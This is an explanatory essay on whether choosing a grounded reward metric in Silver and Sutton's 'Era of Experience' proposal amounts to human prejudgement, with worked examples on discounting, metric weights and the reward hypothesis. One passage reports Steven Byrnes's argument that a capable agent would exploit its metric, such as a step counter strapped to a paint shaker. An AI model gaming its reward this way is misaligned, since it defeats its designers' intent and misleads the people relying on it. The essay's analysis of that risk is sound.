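# Is choosing a grounded metric itself a human prejudgement?

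## What grounded rewards and human prejudgement mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts, observes what follows, and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, it adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward. The agent's builders must decide where the reward comes from. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, it has often come from people who read and scored the system's answers. In April 2025, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a paper by the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, proposed instead using quantities that come from the agent's environment after it acts, such as a user's resting heart rate, an exam result or the level of carbon dioxide in the air. The paper calls such rewards grounded and contrasts them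 with rewards based on "human prejudgement".

One objection to the proposal is that somebody still has to choose heart rate from everything a wearable device could record, decide whose heart rate counts and over how many months, and set how much improvement in it is worth giving up for an extra hour of sleep. These are value judgements, claims about what matters or how much, and measurement alone cannot settle them. If so, human judgement has moved from scoring actions to designing the metric. Whether the objection succeeds depends a good deal on what "prejudgement" means, and the word can cover two different things.

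### How an agent learns from reward

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At step t, the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. One step later, the environment returns a new observation and a reward, Rₜ₊₁, which is always a single number. The environment is everything the agent cannot change at will. It includes the calculation of the reward, because that calculation defines the agent's task.

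The agent's aim is to maximise a sum of all the rewards still to come, in which later ones usually count for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + γ³Rₜ₊₄ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much each later period counts relative to the one before. At γ = 0, only the next reward matters. Discounting is used partly for mathematical convenience. If γ is below 1 and rewards are limited in size, the discounted sum stays finite even if the agent runs forever. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99.

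The discount factor γ also affects which actions the agent chooses. Suppose a health agent receives one reward a day and is considering an exercise plan whose benefits appear next month. With γ at 0.9, a reward that arrives thirty days after tomorrow's counts for about 4 per cent as much as tomorrow's, so the agent gives the plan's benefits almost no weight. With γ at 0.99, the later reward counts for about 74 per cent as much, which is enough for those benefits to weigh heavily in the agent's choice.

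The agent cannot know in advance what its actions will bring, so it estimates the reward to expect from them. It tries actions, tracks the rewards that follow, and shifts towards the actions that have led to larger total rewards. Many agents store these estimates in a value function, which forecasts how much reward will follow from a given situation. "Value" here refers to expected reward, not moral value.

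A standard teaching example is a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. It earns +1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. The numbers of cans and rescues are facts about the office, but the designer decided that one rescue is as bad as three cans are good. If the penalty were −30, the robot would have far less reason to keep searching on a low battery. Because the reward has to be one number, a designer who cares about more than one thing must weigh them against each other in this way. A metric is the full rule that turns measurements into a reward. It specifies the quantities, whether more or less of each is better, the period, the people it covers, and the weights.

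### Scores from raters and measurements from the world

Suppose a health agent advises its user to swim in the morning instead of running in the evening. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), an expert reads the advice and judges whether it is good, or picks the best of several pieces of advice, and that judgement becomes the reward. The agent learns to give advice that experts approve of. The reward does not depend on whether the user went swimming or slept better as a result.

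When an agent is trained on measured outcomes, it gives advice, the user follows it or doesn't, and a wearable device records what happens over the next weeks. The reward comes from those records. This is slower, as Silver and Sutton acknowledge. Real-world trials of a new drug take time however well an AI system designed it, and they think such delays may naturally limit the pace of AI self-improvement.

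A rater who scores the advice both forecasts what it will lead to and judges whether that result would be good. The chapter touches on the forecast when it remarks that RLHF did without value functions by using human experts in place of the machine's own estimates. Measuring the outcome makes the rater's forecast unnecessary, but it does much less to replace the judgement of whether the outcome is good. Somebody, or some rule, still has to determine whether a record of seven hours' sleep and a resting pulse of 62 counts as better or worse.

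### What the chapter counts as grounded

Silver and Sutton define prejudgement by its timing. A reward is prejudged when people determine it "in absence of" the consequences of the agent's actions. Their examples are an expert judging a health agent's advice, an educational assistant's teaching, or a science agent's proposed experiment. Their main complaint is that an agent trained on such rewards cannot discover strategies its raters fail to appreciate.

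They offer a grounded replacement for each of these cases. The health assistant could combine resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity levels. A language tutor could use the learner's exam results. A science agent aiming to reduce global warming might use observed carbon dioxide levels, and one looking for a stronger material might use tensile strength (how much pull a material withstands before it breaks) or Young's modulus (how stiffly it resists stretching). The materials figures would come from a simulator, so "grounded" means that the number comes from whatever environment the agent acts in, which need not be the physical world.

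The same goes for AlphaProof, a mathematics program that the authors cite as an early success of learning from experience. It began with around a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a formal proving system, which is software that checks proofs mechanically. TechRepublic's *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?* dates the start of the authors' new era to AlphaProof in 2024. It places this after an era of simulation, which included the Go program AlphaGo, and an era of human data, which opened with the language model GPT-3.

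AlphaProof is an easy case, though. A formal proof is either valid or invalid, and hardly anyone disputes that a prover should aim for valid ones. The chapter contrasts this with everyday life, where agents face "open-ended problems with a plurality of seemingly ill-defined rewards". The new proposal has to work for these open-ended problems.

The paper lists more than twenty quantities found in the world to show that there are plenty to use as rewards. Some are physical, such as distance, speed, power and energy consumption. Others come from commerce (profit, sales, cost, income, stocks) or from the body and mind (hunger, pleasure and pain, health metrics). The list also includes likes, visits, accuracy, error rates, yields, productivity and economic indicators. It even includes "success", which, unlike distance or speed, can't be measured until somebody has said what counts as success.

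The list also doesn't specify whether each quantity should go up or down. Often this is obvious, as with errors, but sometimes it depends on who sets the reward. A household would reward an agent for cutting energy consumption, while a company that sells electricity might reward it for increasing consumption. Heart rate, sales and the other quantities on the list are grounded signals, meaning they can be measured after the agent acts. They become a grounded reward only once a metric gives them a direction and a weight.

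People's own reports can also be grounded. In the chapter's examples, a user reports whether a cake was tasty, how tired they felt after exercise, or how much a headache hurts, and an assistant uses the answers to improve its recipes, fitness suggestions or choice of medication. These reports are very subjective, but they count as grounded because users give them after the action and describe how it affected them. *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing*, an article in The Decoder, likewise interprets the chapter as keeping a role for human feedback as long as it is grounded in an action's consequences.

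Silver and Sutton's distinction is not between humans and instruments, although they blur it once by writing of "grounded, non-human reward signals". They are more careful in a footnote, where they write that experience and human data are not exact opposites. Their example is a dog, which learns only from experience, though that experience includes people.

Timing alone does not determine whether a reward is grounded, because the answer also depends on which consequence the reward is supposed to track. Imagine that a chatbot recommends a treatment for back pain and the user clicks a thumbs-up on reading the answer. The click is grounded as a measure of whether the text pleased its reader, because the reading has already happened, but as a measure of whether the treatment helps the back, it is a prejudgement by a person with no medical training. Someone therefore has to choose the consequence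 before anyone can tell whether a given reward is grounded in the relevant way.

### Two senses of prejudgement

Choosing a grounded metric is also a judgement made in advance, so two kinds of prejudgement need separate names. The chapter discusses prejudgement of actions, which means scoring an action before its consequences are known, as an expert does when marking a recipe without baking it. Choosing a metric is prejudgement of ends, which means deciding, before the agent acts, which consequences will count as good.

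The cake example shows how a reward can involve one kind of prejudgement without the other. Suppose a recipe agent bakes for one customer, who eats a slice of each cake and scores it from 1 to 10, and that score is the whole reward. No pastry chef vets the recipes, so nobody prejudges the agent's actions. If the agent tries miso in the icing and the customer loves it, the agent learns to use miso, whatever a chef would have said beforehand.

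Yet before the first cake was baked, somebody had decided to reward taste and ignore sugar, price and washing-up. They had also decided to ask this customer rather than the rest of the family, and to ask just after the slice rather than the next morning. In an invented example, cake A scores 9 for taste and has 40 grams of sugar per slice, while cake B scores 7 and has 20 grams. If the reward is taste alone, A wins by two points. If the rule deducts 0.2 of a point per gram of sugar, A falls to 1 and B to 3, and the agent will learn to bake B. The cakes tie at a deduction of 0.1 of a point per gram. Both rules use the same taste and sugar figures, all taken after baking. They differ only in the weight given to sugar, and tasting more cake will not by itself reveal what that weight should be.

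A trainer can also prejudge actions when the goal is already settled. The goal of chess is about as settled as a goal can be, because the rules define winning, and the natural reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. A trainer who also rewards the program for capturing pieces has prejudged actions. Captures often help, but a program rewarded for them may find ways to take pieces and lose the game. The trainer's mistake is in predicting which actions lead to a win, and removing the extra rewards fixes it. The cake example has no such simple fix, because without any judgement about which consequences are good, a recipe agent has no reward to learn from.

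Silver and Sutton appear to have set out to remove prejudgement of actions and leave prejudgement of ends to people. Their definition of prejudgement covers only the scoring of actions. In each of the chapter's examples, a goal comes first and the measurements serve it: the user has health goals or wants to learn Spanish, and the science agent has the goal of reducing global warming. In the conclusion, they write that people will be able to direct agents towards any combination of grounded signals, which presupposes that someone does the directing.

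Some of their wording suggests more than that. They ask where rewards come from "if not from human data" and answer with the long list of quantities, as though being measurable were enough to make a quantity a reward. They do add that pursuing a single signal would not let people steer an AI system towards whatever they want, and they sketch a way for users' feedback to adjust the reward as the agent learns. But a reader who remembers the slogan about human prejudgement and forgets the definition could still think that measurement removes human values from the reward, which the chapter does not argue.

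The objection about prejudgement is easy to confuse with a different complaint about the proposal, which concerns what agents do with a metric once they have it. Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes the proposal as a system that picks coefficients on, say, a hundred measured inputs, from a user's body mass index to a company's profits. He argues that a capable agent would exploit any such reward. An agent rewarded for steps, for example, might take the step counter off its owner and strap it to a paint shaker. The objection about prejudgement would stand even if no agent exploited its metric, because it concerns who decided that steps were worth counting.

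There are four main responses to this question. One can argue that measured consequences do replace the kind of prejudgement that limits what an agent can learn, and that the proposal never needed to stop people from choosing goals. Critics can reply that the judgement has only moved from the raters who scored actions to whoever selects the quantities, period, population and weights. Others can accept that people choose the metric but deny that this makes its results subjective, since the measurements can still be independent of anyone's opinion. Finally, users can make the choice themselves, through the goals they state and the feedback they give while the agent learns, so that no designer has to fix the metric in advance.

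## The view that measured consequences replace prejudgement

Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on human ratings learns to do whatever its raters recognise as good, so if they undervalue an action, the agent will too. An agent trained on measured outcomes can find out that the action works. This argument against prejudging actions doesn't address the prejudgement of ends.

### The ceiling argument

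Suppose a fitness assistant can recommend two programmes, and a trainer reads each one and scores it from 0 to 10. The trainer gives 8 to three runs a week, which looks sensible, and 4 to short bursts of stair climbing through the day, which looks odd. Suppose also that two months of running lowers users' resting pulse by an average of 3 beats a minute, and two months of stair climbing lowers it by 6. If the trainer's scores are the reward, the assistant learns to recommend running. It may try recommending the stairs hundreds of times, but it gets a 4 each time and so learns to recommend them less often. If the drop in pulse is the reward, it learns from the same trials to prefer the stairs.

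Extra practice can't rescue the assistant that learns from the trainer. Write q(a) for the average benefit of an action a, on the trainer's scale, and e(a) for the trainer's error about it. The reward is then

r(a) = q(a) + e(a)

and the agent learns to choose the action with the largest r. More trials give it a better estimate of r, error included. Pulse readings contain errors too, since people differ and have good and bad weeks, but these tend to average out. If individual results have a standard deviation of 5 beats, the average over n users has a standard error of 5/√n, which is 0.5 of a beat for 100 users and 0.05 for 10,000. A trainer who underrates the stairs by 4 points still underrates them by 4 points after 10,000 users.

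For some tasks, no competent rater exists. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Javed, Sutton's former student and co-founder, gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation. To prepare training examples for it, a team would need experts who knew how such a drone should fly. A drone that learns from its own flights doesn't need those experts. Javed also says that if he copied Sutton's mouth movements exactly while saying "Paris", he would make a different sound because their bodies differ. A listener can tell whether the word came out right but can't usefully say which muscles the speaker should move.

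When Silver and Sutton introduce grounded rewards, they write that an agent cannot discover strategies its rater underappreciates. They later make the much stronger claim that "agents cannot go beyond existing human knowledge", which doesn't follow, because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one. An editor can prefer a sentence she could not have written, and a program that generates a thousand sentences and learns from her favourites may end up writing better than she does. The agent is limited by what raters can recognise, which is often well beyond what they can do themselves.

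Raters can also learn. A trainer who sees the stair climbers' pulse records will probably rate that programme above 4 next time. The ratings will then have improved because somebody measured the outcome, which is close to what Silver and Sutton recommend.

### The evidence from games and proofs

Early evidence came from board games. Gerald Tesauro, a strong backgammon player, wrote TD-Gammon, a program that learned by playing against itself. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), the psychologist Stephen Hanson recalls that Tesauro was shocked when it started to beat him. In the 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AlphaGo was largely a scaled-up version of the same process, with a new way of searching through moves. AlphaGo beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and Hanson recalls that people were astonished by openings and board shapes that nobody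 had seen before. Experts who scored each move by how sound it looked might well have given some of these moves low scores.

AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned Go and chess without human knowledge of how to play them well. Sutton, who plays chess, told Patel how much AlphaZero's style impressed him. It gives up pieces for a better position and will stay behind on pieces for a long time. A trainer who rewarded every capture would have discouraged this way of playing.

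A program rewarded only for winning still has to learn something from the moves in the middle, and Sutton's answer is temporal-difference learning, a method he helped to invent. The agent uses its value function V to forecast the final result from each position S. After a move, it compares the new forecast with the old one:

δ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

In the middle of a chess game the reward R is zero, and the discount factor γ can be set to 1. Suppose that taking a knight raises the forecast from 0 to 0.2, where +1 is a certain win and −1 a certain loss. Then δ is +0.2, and the agent becomes more likely to make that capture. If the capture turns out to be a trap and the forecast drops to −0.4, the next δ is −0.6, and the agent lowers its forecast for the position after the capture. The agent therefore learns to value captures only as far as they help it win, whereas a fixed bonus set by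 a designer would not be corrected in this way.

AlphaZero's superiority to AlphaGo is weaker evidence for grounded rewards than it first appears, because both programs took their reward from the result of the game, not from experts' scores of their moves. Sutton attributes the improvement to dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience. The comparison suggests that human knowledge of good play can hold a program back, but it doesn't directly test whether human ratings make a worse reward than outcomes do. That would require training the same agent once on experts' scores and once on results, and Silver and Sutton report no such experiment.

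AlphaProof extended the approach to mathematics. It started with about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more. It was rewarded for correct proofs, however strange they looked, and Silver and Sutton write that it learned to prove theorems in a manner quite different from human mathematicians. It reached silver-medal standard on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. *The pros and cons of reinforcement learning in physical science* (Harris, 2025) points out that it was not yet outperforming the best human mathematicians.

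AlphaProof started from human proofs, so its success doesn't support discarding human knowledge. Sutton doesn't argue for that either. He said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that prior knowledge and learning should be friends, but that in practice researchers fond of existing human knowledge have tended to neglect learning.

By 2025, training on checkable answers had spread to language models. Silver and Sutton cite DeepSeek-R1, released that January by the Chinese company DeepSeek, as a success in informal mathematics, which is written in ordinary language and symbols. DeepSeek's researchers reported that they gave the model "the right incentives" instead of explicitly teaching it how to solve problems, and that it developed advanced problem-solving strategies on its own. Later that year, Patel told Sutton that language models had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and asked why the same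 training could not extend to other domains. Sutton replied that mathematics is different because the consequences of mathematical assumptions can be computed, while the consequences of acting in the physical world have to be learned.

### How often experts misjudge

How much the ceiling limits a field depends on how often its experts give the best option a low score. Measuring outcomes takes months and gains little if experts almost always rank the options correctly, but the gain could be large if they are often wrong.

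Sutton's best-known evidence for this view comes from his own field. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into programs, which were then overtaken by methods that learn or search with more computing power. He gave computer vision as an example in a lecture at MIT, reported in The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). Researchers had programmed systems to detect edges, but systems that learned their own ways of processing images performed better. The specialists had chosen a method in advance and turned out to be wrong about it. However, Sutton picked the cases, and he doesn't count the times when built-in knowledge helped. He told Patel that the lesson was an observation about seventy years of history and need not hold for the next seventy.

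Silver and Sutton also appeal to the history of science. They write that an agent trained on expert answers from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on answers from 1,000 years ago in terms of God. People got past those explanations by making hypotheses, running experiments and observing the results. This is good evidence that expert agreement can be badly wrong and that measurement can correct it. But the example only covers errors about how the world works, which failed predictions expose. It has no bearing on errors about what people should want, if there are such errors.

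Neither kind of evidence shows how often experts prejudge wrongly in the fields where the proposal would matter most. Silver and Sutton expect that relying on measured outcomes "should ultimately lead to better assistance" than relying on an expert's prejudgement of a recipe, an exercise programme or a treatment. They cite no study that compared doctors' or teachers' advance scores for advice with the results. Without such a study, the ceiling argument shows that raters can hold an agent back in these fields, but not by how much.

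### Where Sutton thinks reward comes from

When Patel asked what the reward function of a general agent would be, Sutton answered, "The reward function is arbitrary." He said that in chess it is to win the game, for a squirrel it might involve getting nuts, and for animals in general it is to avoid pain and acquire pleasure. He thought there should also be a component for understanding one's environment better.

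"Arbitrary" could mean that any reward can be plugged into the same learning method, or that no reward is better than any other. His examples fit the first, narrower meaning. The method works the same way for nuts and for checkmate, but it doesn't determine which to pursue. Sutton made a similarly narrow claim in the AIhub conversation, when Hanson asked about *Reward Is Enough*, a 2021 paper he wrote with Silver and two colleagues. Sutton said that reward is enough to specify the problem, and that the paper was not about how to solve it.

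In Sutton's account, the agent doesn't choose its reward. In his lecture slides, *The Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, he describes reward as a special part of what the agent senses, a single number "which is good". He also lists objections, among them "A single number? From outside the mind!?" and the feeling that raising a family or saving the planet is a grander goal than maximising comfort. At a 2023 conference session, which Taha summarised in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, Sutton and the philosopher Julia Haas said that people don't choose their motivations either. For example, someone who enjoys pizza cannot simply decide to dislike it.

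Agents can set their own smaller goals. Sutton showed his MIT audience a video of a baby going from toy to toy, trying to make a sound happen again, and said that an intelligent agent must likewise create its own sub-problems. According to The Tech, the agent in the design he is working on creates these sub-problems in pursuit of reward. The reward itself has to come from elsewhere, whether from evolution, the rules of a game, or the people who build or use the agent.

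The reward hypothesis, which Sutton proposed in 2004, doesn't change this. It states that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward number. Researchers dispute it. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the field's implicit assumptions and proposes relaxing it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) discusses earlier examples of rankings of behaviour that someone might want but that a reward based only on the agent's latest experience cannot express. Even if the hypothesis were true, it would guarantee that some reward function expresses a given goal, but it wouldn't determine which goal to express. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* treats goals as coming before the environment's dynamics, the rules by which actions lead to results.

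Sutton usually applies words like "right" to actions, which he judges against a goal that is already in place. "Without a goal, there's no sense of right or wrong or better or worse," he told Patel. He was criticizing language models, which he thinks lack a goal and so have no right thing to say. Read literally, the remark also means that nothing in the learning process could show the goal itself to be mistaken.

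His remarks on human goals are harder to interpret. At the same Toronto conference in 2023, as Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he called it arrogant to presume that human objectives are optimal, and asked who should have the authority to define an AI system's goals. If goals are never correct or incorrect, then no goals are optimal, including human ones. If he meant that an AI system might have better goals than ours, he would need a standard for comparing them. Reward can't be that standard, because each system's reward already expresses that system's own goals.

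Sutton's other remarks suggest that he distrusts a single authority over goals more than he believes in a correct set of goals. When Patel proposed giving AI systems "prosocial values", Sutton asked whether there were any universal values that everyone could agree on. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports a 2025 talk in which he counted calls to align AI with people's goals as a form of centralised control. He preferred cooperation between people and machines that pursue different goals. This is a political view about who should set goals, and he did not reach it by measuring outcomes.

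### From Go to health and education

In Go and formal proof, people settled what counts as success before training began. Go players had agreed on the rules for deciding who wins long before AlphaGo existed. Sutton conceded this about mathematics when he told Patel that the systems "are in some way given that goal to find the proof".

The rules also fix what each move does. Sutton said on the Sequoia Capital podcast that planning is possible in games because we know how the moves work, and in mathematics because we know what each proof step does. This is hard to reconcile with Harris's statement that AlphaZero was never taught the rules of Go. Sutton also claimed that nobody in the field had yet learned a model of the world and then planned with it. That is too strong, since his chapter with Silver cites a program that mastered Atari games, Go, chess and shogi by planning with a learned model.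 Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built from concepts the agent has discovered for itself. Even the narrower claim matters for health, where nobody can write down how a month of stair climbing will change a particular person's heart.

Trials in health and education are also slow and expensive. If a million users each tried one eight-week exercise programme after another, they would produce about 6.5 million results a year and would need some fifteen years to match AlphaProof's hundred million proofs. The physicist Kyle Cranmer said on a panel that Harris reported that reinforcement learning should work well where experiments are fast and essentially free, but that experiments on a real physical system take time and money even when nothing breaks.

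Some of them do break things. Another panellist, Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad, helps run an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider, where people adjust the magnets that steer the protons. A learning agent could in principle do this job, but a wrong move would send the protons into a wall and melt the beam pipe. Silver, also on the panel, agreed that the method belongs in areas where mistakes are small and the agent can learn from them to avoid big ones.

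This brings back some prejudgement of actions. Before a health agent tries an unfamiliar drug dose on anyone, somebody has to judge, without knowing the consequences, whether a mistake would be small. If a cautious doctor vetoes a dose that would have worked, the agent never learns that it works, just as it wouldn't have learned from a low rating. The ceiling is higher than under ratings, because the doctor only has to rule out dangerous options and needn't pick the best of the safe ones, but it is likely to be lowest where mistakes are most serious.

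Slow outcomes cause a related difficulty. Resting pulse may respond to exercise within weeks, while heart disease can take decades to appear. An agent that must learn this year needs a proxy, a measured quantity that stands in for the thing people care about. Whoever chooses resting pulse as the proxy is forecasting that a lower pulse now means better health later. That forecast is about facts, and experts can get it wrong just as they can misjudge an exercise plan. If b(a) is the gap between what the proxy records and the benefit people want, the reward becomes q(a) + b(a). Averaging over more users doesn't remove b, any more than it removed the trainer's error e. Long-term studies can correct the forecast, but they may take decades.

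Within these limits, the ceiling argument applies. Once a user has decided that she wants a lower resting pulse, and the programmes on offer are safe, her pulse is better evidence of how well they work than the opinion of a trainer who has only read them. Similarly, if a student needs to pass a particular Spanish exam and an agent finds that teaching the past tense before the present raises marks, the marks should count for more than a teacher's doubts about the order.

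The exam can also make the reward depend on a rater's judgement again. Suppose half the marks come from an oral test, and the examiner marks down Caribbean pronunciation because she learned her Spanish in Madrid. The marks are grounded, since she gives them after the teaching. Yet an agent trained on them will steer its students away from an accent that millions of native speakers use, and more exams with the same examiner won't correct this.

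## The view that judgement moves into the choice of metric

The examiner who marks down Caribbean pronunciation puts her own preferences into the data. Critics of grounded rewards can make the broader claim that even when every instrument is accurate and there is no examiner, somebody has to decide what to do with the readings, and that this decision is a judgement about what matters.

### Why measurements leave the metric open

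A health agent could be rewarded each month for lowering its user's resting pulse. A wearable device records the pulse after the agent has given its advice, so the reward is grounded. If the sign were reversed, the agent would be rewarded for raising the pulse instead. This reward would be just as grounded because it would use the same readings, but an agent that maximised it would learn to make its user less fit.

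The objection generalises from this case:

1. A reward is grounded if it is a function of signals recorded after the agent acts.
2. If f is such a function, so is −f, and so is every other formula that uses the same signals. They are all equally grounded.
3. These functions rank the agent's possible actions differently.
4. Being grounded therefore doesn't determine which function to use, and something other than the measurements has to.
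5. When people build the agent, that something is their judgement about which consequences are good.

A defender of grounded rewards could reply that equally grounded rewards are not equally sensible, and that nobody would reward an agent for raising a healthy person's pulse. That's true, but the reason doesn't come from the pulse readings. People want to live long and feel well, and they believe that a slower resting pulse usually goes with a healthier heart. Research can support that belief, but the wish for a long life is not a research finding. For a patient whose heart beats dangerously slowly, a cardiologist would want to reward a faster pulse instead.

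Designers could also hand the choice to another AI system, but that system would need some criterion for comparing metrics, and the same argument would apply to that criterion.

These points are familiar to people who work on reinforcement learning. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats it as routine that whoever sets up the agent defines the reward function to encourage the behaviour they want. Somebody also has to set the weights and trade-offs within that function. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes Silver, Sutton and two colleagues as writing that a single reward number can represent "weighted combinations of objectives" and "different trade-offs over time".

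### What each symbol in a metric decides

A simple metric adds up measured changes over people, quantities and periods:

M = Σᵢ aᵢ Σₖ wₖ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ xᵢₖₜ

The measurement is xᵢₖₜ, the change in quantity k for person i during period t. The designer supplies nearly everything else. The range of i determines whose outcomes count, and aᵢ determines how much each person counts relative to the others. The range of k is the list of quantities. The sign of wₖ determines whether more of a quantity is better or worse, and its size determines how much of one quantity makes up for the loss of another. The periods run from 1 to the horizon T, after which nothing counts. The discount factor γ determines how much weight later periods have.

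Some decisions are easy to overlook because they have no symbol in the formula. The designer has to choose the baseline from which a "change" is measured, such as last year's reading or what would have happened without the agent. The designer also chooses the units. If sleep is recorded in minutes instead of hours, each reading becomes 60 times as large, so the weight on sleep has to be divided by 60 to keep the metric the same. A designer who sets every weight to 1 to stay neutral has therefore let the choice of units determine how much sleep counts relative to fitness.

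Adding individual totals together is itself a choice, because in a sum a large gain for one person can make up for a loss to another. A designer who found that unacceptable could use the same readings but take the lowest individual total as the reward, and the agent would then work for whoever was doing worst.

### Two exercise programmes

An invented example shows how much these choices can matter. A health agent compares two programmes for a user who lives with a partner. Programme A is an intensive course at a gym every evening. The user gets fit quickly but sleeps badly, drops out after a year and keeps only the fitness already gained. Meanwhile, the partner stays at home with the children and gives up running. Programme B starts gently, and its benefits come later. The entries below are changes in points, and higher scores are better.

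| Measured change | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| User's fitness, year 1 | +6 | +2 |
| User's fitness, year 2 | 0 | +8 |
| User's sleep, year 1 | −4 | +1 |
| Partner's fitness, year 1 | −10 | 0 |

If the metric counts only the user's fitness in the first year, A wins by 6 to 2. Adding any one of the other rows at full weight makes B win.

| What the metric counts | A | B | A and B tie at |
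|---|---|---|---|
| User's year-1 fitness | 6 | 2 | |
| The same, plus year-1 sleep | 2 | 3 | a sleep weight of 0.8 |
| The same, plus year-2 fitness | 6 | 10 | a discount factor of 0.5 |
| The same, plus partner's fitness | −4 | 2 | a partner weight of 0.4 |

With a weight w on sleep, A scores 6 − 4w and B scores 2 + w, so they tie when w is 0.8. Two designers can both be right about how A and B affected people's bodies and still get agents that recommend different options. One who values a point of sleep at half a point of fitness will get an agent that recommends A, while one who values them equally will get an agent that recommends B.

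Small weights can also add up. If the metric includes all four rows, with weight w on sleep, discount factor γ and weight p on the partner, A wins only when

5w + 8γ + 10p < 4

With w at 0.3, γ at 0.2 and p at 0.1, each value is well below its own break-even point, but the left side comes to 4.1 and B wins. Someone who checked the three choices one at a time would conclude that none of them made a difference.

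The discount factor is the choice most likely to be mistaken for a purely technical setting. An agent that works in daily steps needs a daily discount factor, and both 0.99 and 0.999 seem to give distant rewards plenty of weight. But a reward 365 days away keeps only about 3% of its value at 0.99, compared with about 69% at 0.999. If the agent receives one reward at the end of each year, and only the user's fitness counts, B scores about 2.2 at 0.99 and about 7.6 at 0.999. A scores 6 at both. An engineer who picked one of these settings to make training more stable would also have decided whether the user's second year was worth waiting for.

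Facts can settle some of these disputes. If the partner had lost 3 points instead of 10, A would win at every partner weight up to 1, so nobody would need to agree on the exact weight. If A had raised the user's first-year fitness by only 1 point, B would be better in every row, so it would win under any positive weights. The objection is therefore strongest when the options involve real trade-offs.

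### From a preference ordering to a reward

The reward hypothesis is Sutton's claim that maximising a single reward number can capture any goal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, by Michael Bowling and three colleagues, works out exactly when the claim holds. Their theorem supports the critics on the main point, because it derives a reward from somebody's preferences without showing how to derive the preferences themselves.

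They start with histories, which are finite records of what an agent observed and did, such as two years of pulse readings and exercise sessions. A goal is an ordering of histories from better to worse, and also of gambles between histories, since an agent can rarely be sure what its actions will lead to. The theorem requires the ordering to meet five conditions:

- Completeness: it ranks every pair of options, if only as a tie.
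- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, there is some probability p at which a gamble that gives A with probability p, and otherwise C, is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step s at the start of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by γ(s), a number from 0 to 1.

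The economists' standard theory of rational choice, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, consists of the conditions from completeness to continuity. They guarantee that some utility function u gives every history a number that matches the ordering. They don't guarantee a practical reward, because the reward for today's session might depend on everything the user has ever done. Temporal γ-indifference removes that dependence. An ordering meets all five conditions if and only if there is a reward r and a discount γ, each depending only on the current step, such that

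u(s·h) = r(s) + γ(s)u(h)

where s·h is the step s followed by the history h.

A user who likes variety would break the last condition. After a run she would rather swim next, and after a swim she would rather run, so the better continuation depends on what came before. The usual fix is to let the reward function take the previous session into account.

Bowling and colleagues show that the ordering determines the reward r up to a positive scale factor. Doubling every reward leaves the goal unchanged, but multiplying by −1 reverses it, as it did with the resting pulse. The ordering also determines the discounts, so in this theory they reflect part of what somebody wants.

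The paper includes an algorithm that takes an ordering as its input and returns the reward and the discounts. It sorts the outcomes, then finds each one's break-even gamble between the best and the worst. The same kind of question would find the weight on sleep in the exercise example. Ask the user to compare a certain outcome, 6 points of fitness gained and 4 of sleep lost, with a gamble. With probability p she gains the fitness and loses no sleep, and otherwise she gains no fitness and loses the sleep anyway. If fitness and sleep simply add up, she will find the two equally good when

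p = 6/(6 + 4w)

An answer of 75 per cent means that w is 0.5, and A wins by 4 to 2.5. An answer of 60 per cent means that w is 1, and B wins by 3 to 2. Two people with identical pulse and sleep records could give these different answers.

The theorem is an equivalence, so a designer can also write the reward first. The reward then implies a complete ordering of histories, even if nobody holds that ordering or has ever examined it. Either way, the choice of ordering has to come from outside the theorem.

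Bowling and colleagues also cover the case in which a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent does the maximising. They call the goals in this case "objective goals", meaning only that the goals come from outside the agent, so they can still depend on someone's opinion.

Some reasonable goals do not meet the conditions. Suppose the user wants to get as fit as possible, provided that the partner's fitness does not fall on average. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with such a limit can violate both independence and continuity, so that no single reward of this form captures them. Completeness can also fail. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* points out that accepting the reward hypothesis excludes goals whose values cannot be compared or put on a common scale. A designer who writes a weighted sum has therefore decided both the weights and that a large enough gain for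 the user could make up for any loss to the partner.

Even one person's preferences may be inconsistent over time. Bowling and colleagues mention someone who would rather have $110 in 101 days than $100 in 100 days, but who takes the $100 when the hundredth day arrives. A metric built from her preferences has to follow either her original plan or her later impatience, and she can sincerely report both.

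### Constructs and proxies

So far the example has treated "fitness" as something a device can measure directly, but no device can. Fitness is what social scientists call a construct, something they want to know about but cannot observe directly. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, give mathematical ability as an example. A mathematics exam is a procedure for measuring it, much as a thermometer is a device for measuring temperature. Researchers then train a system to predict or improve a quantity called the target variable, which is often a proxy for the construct.

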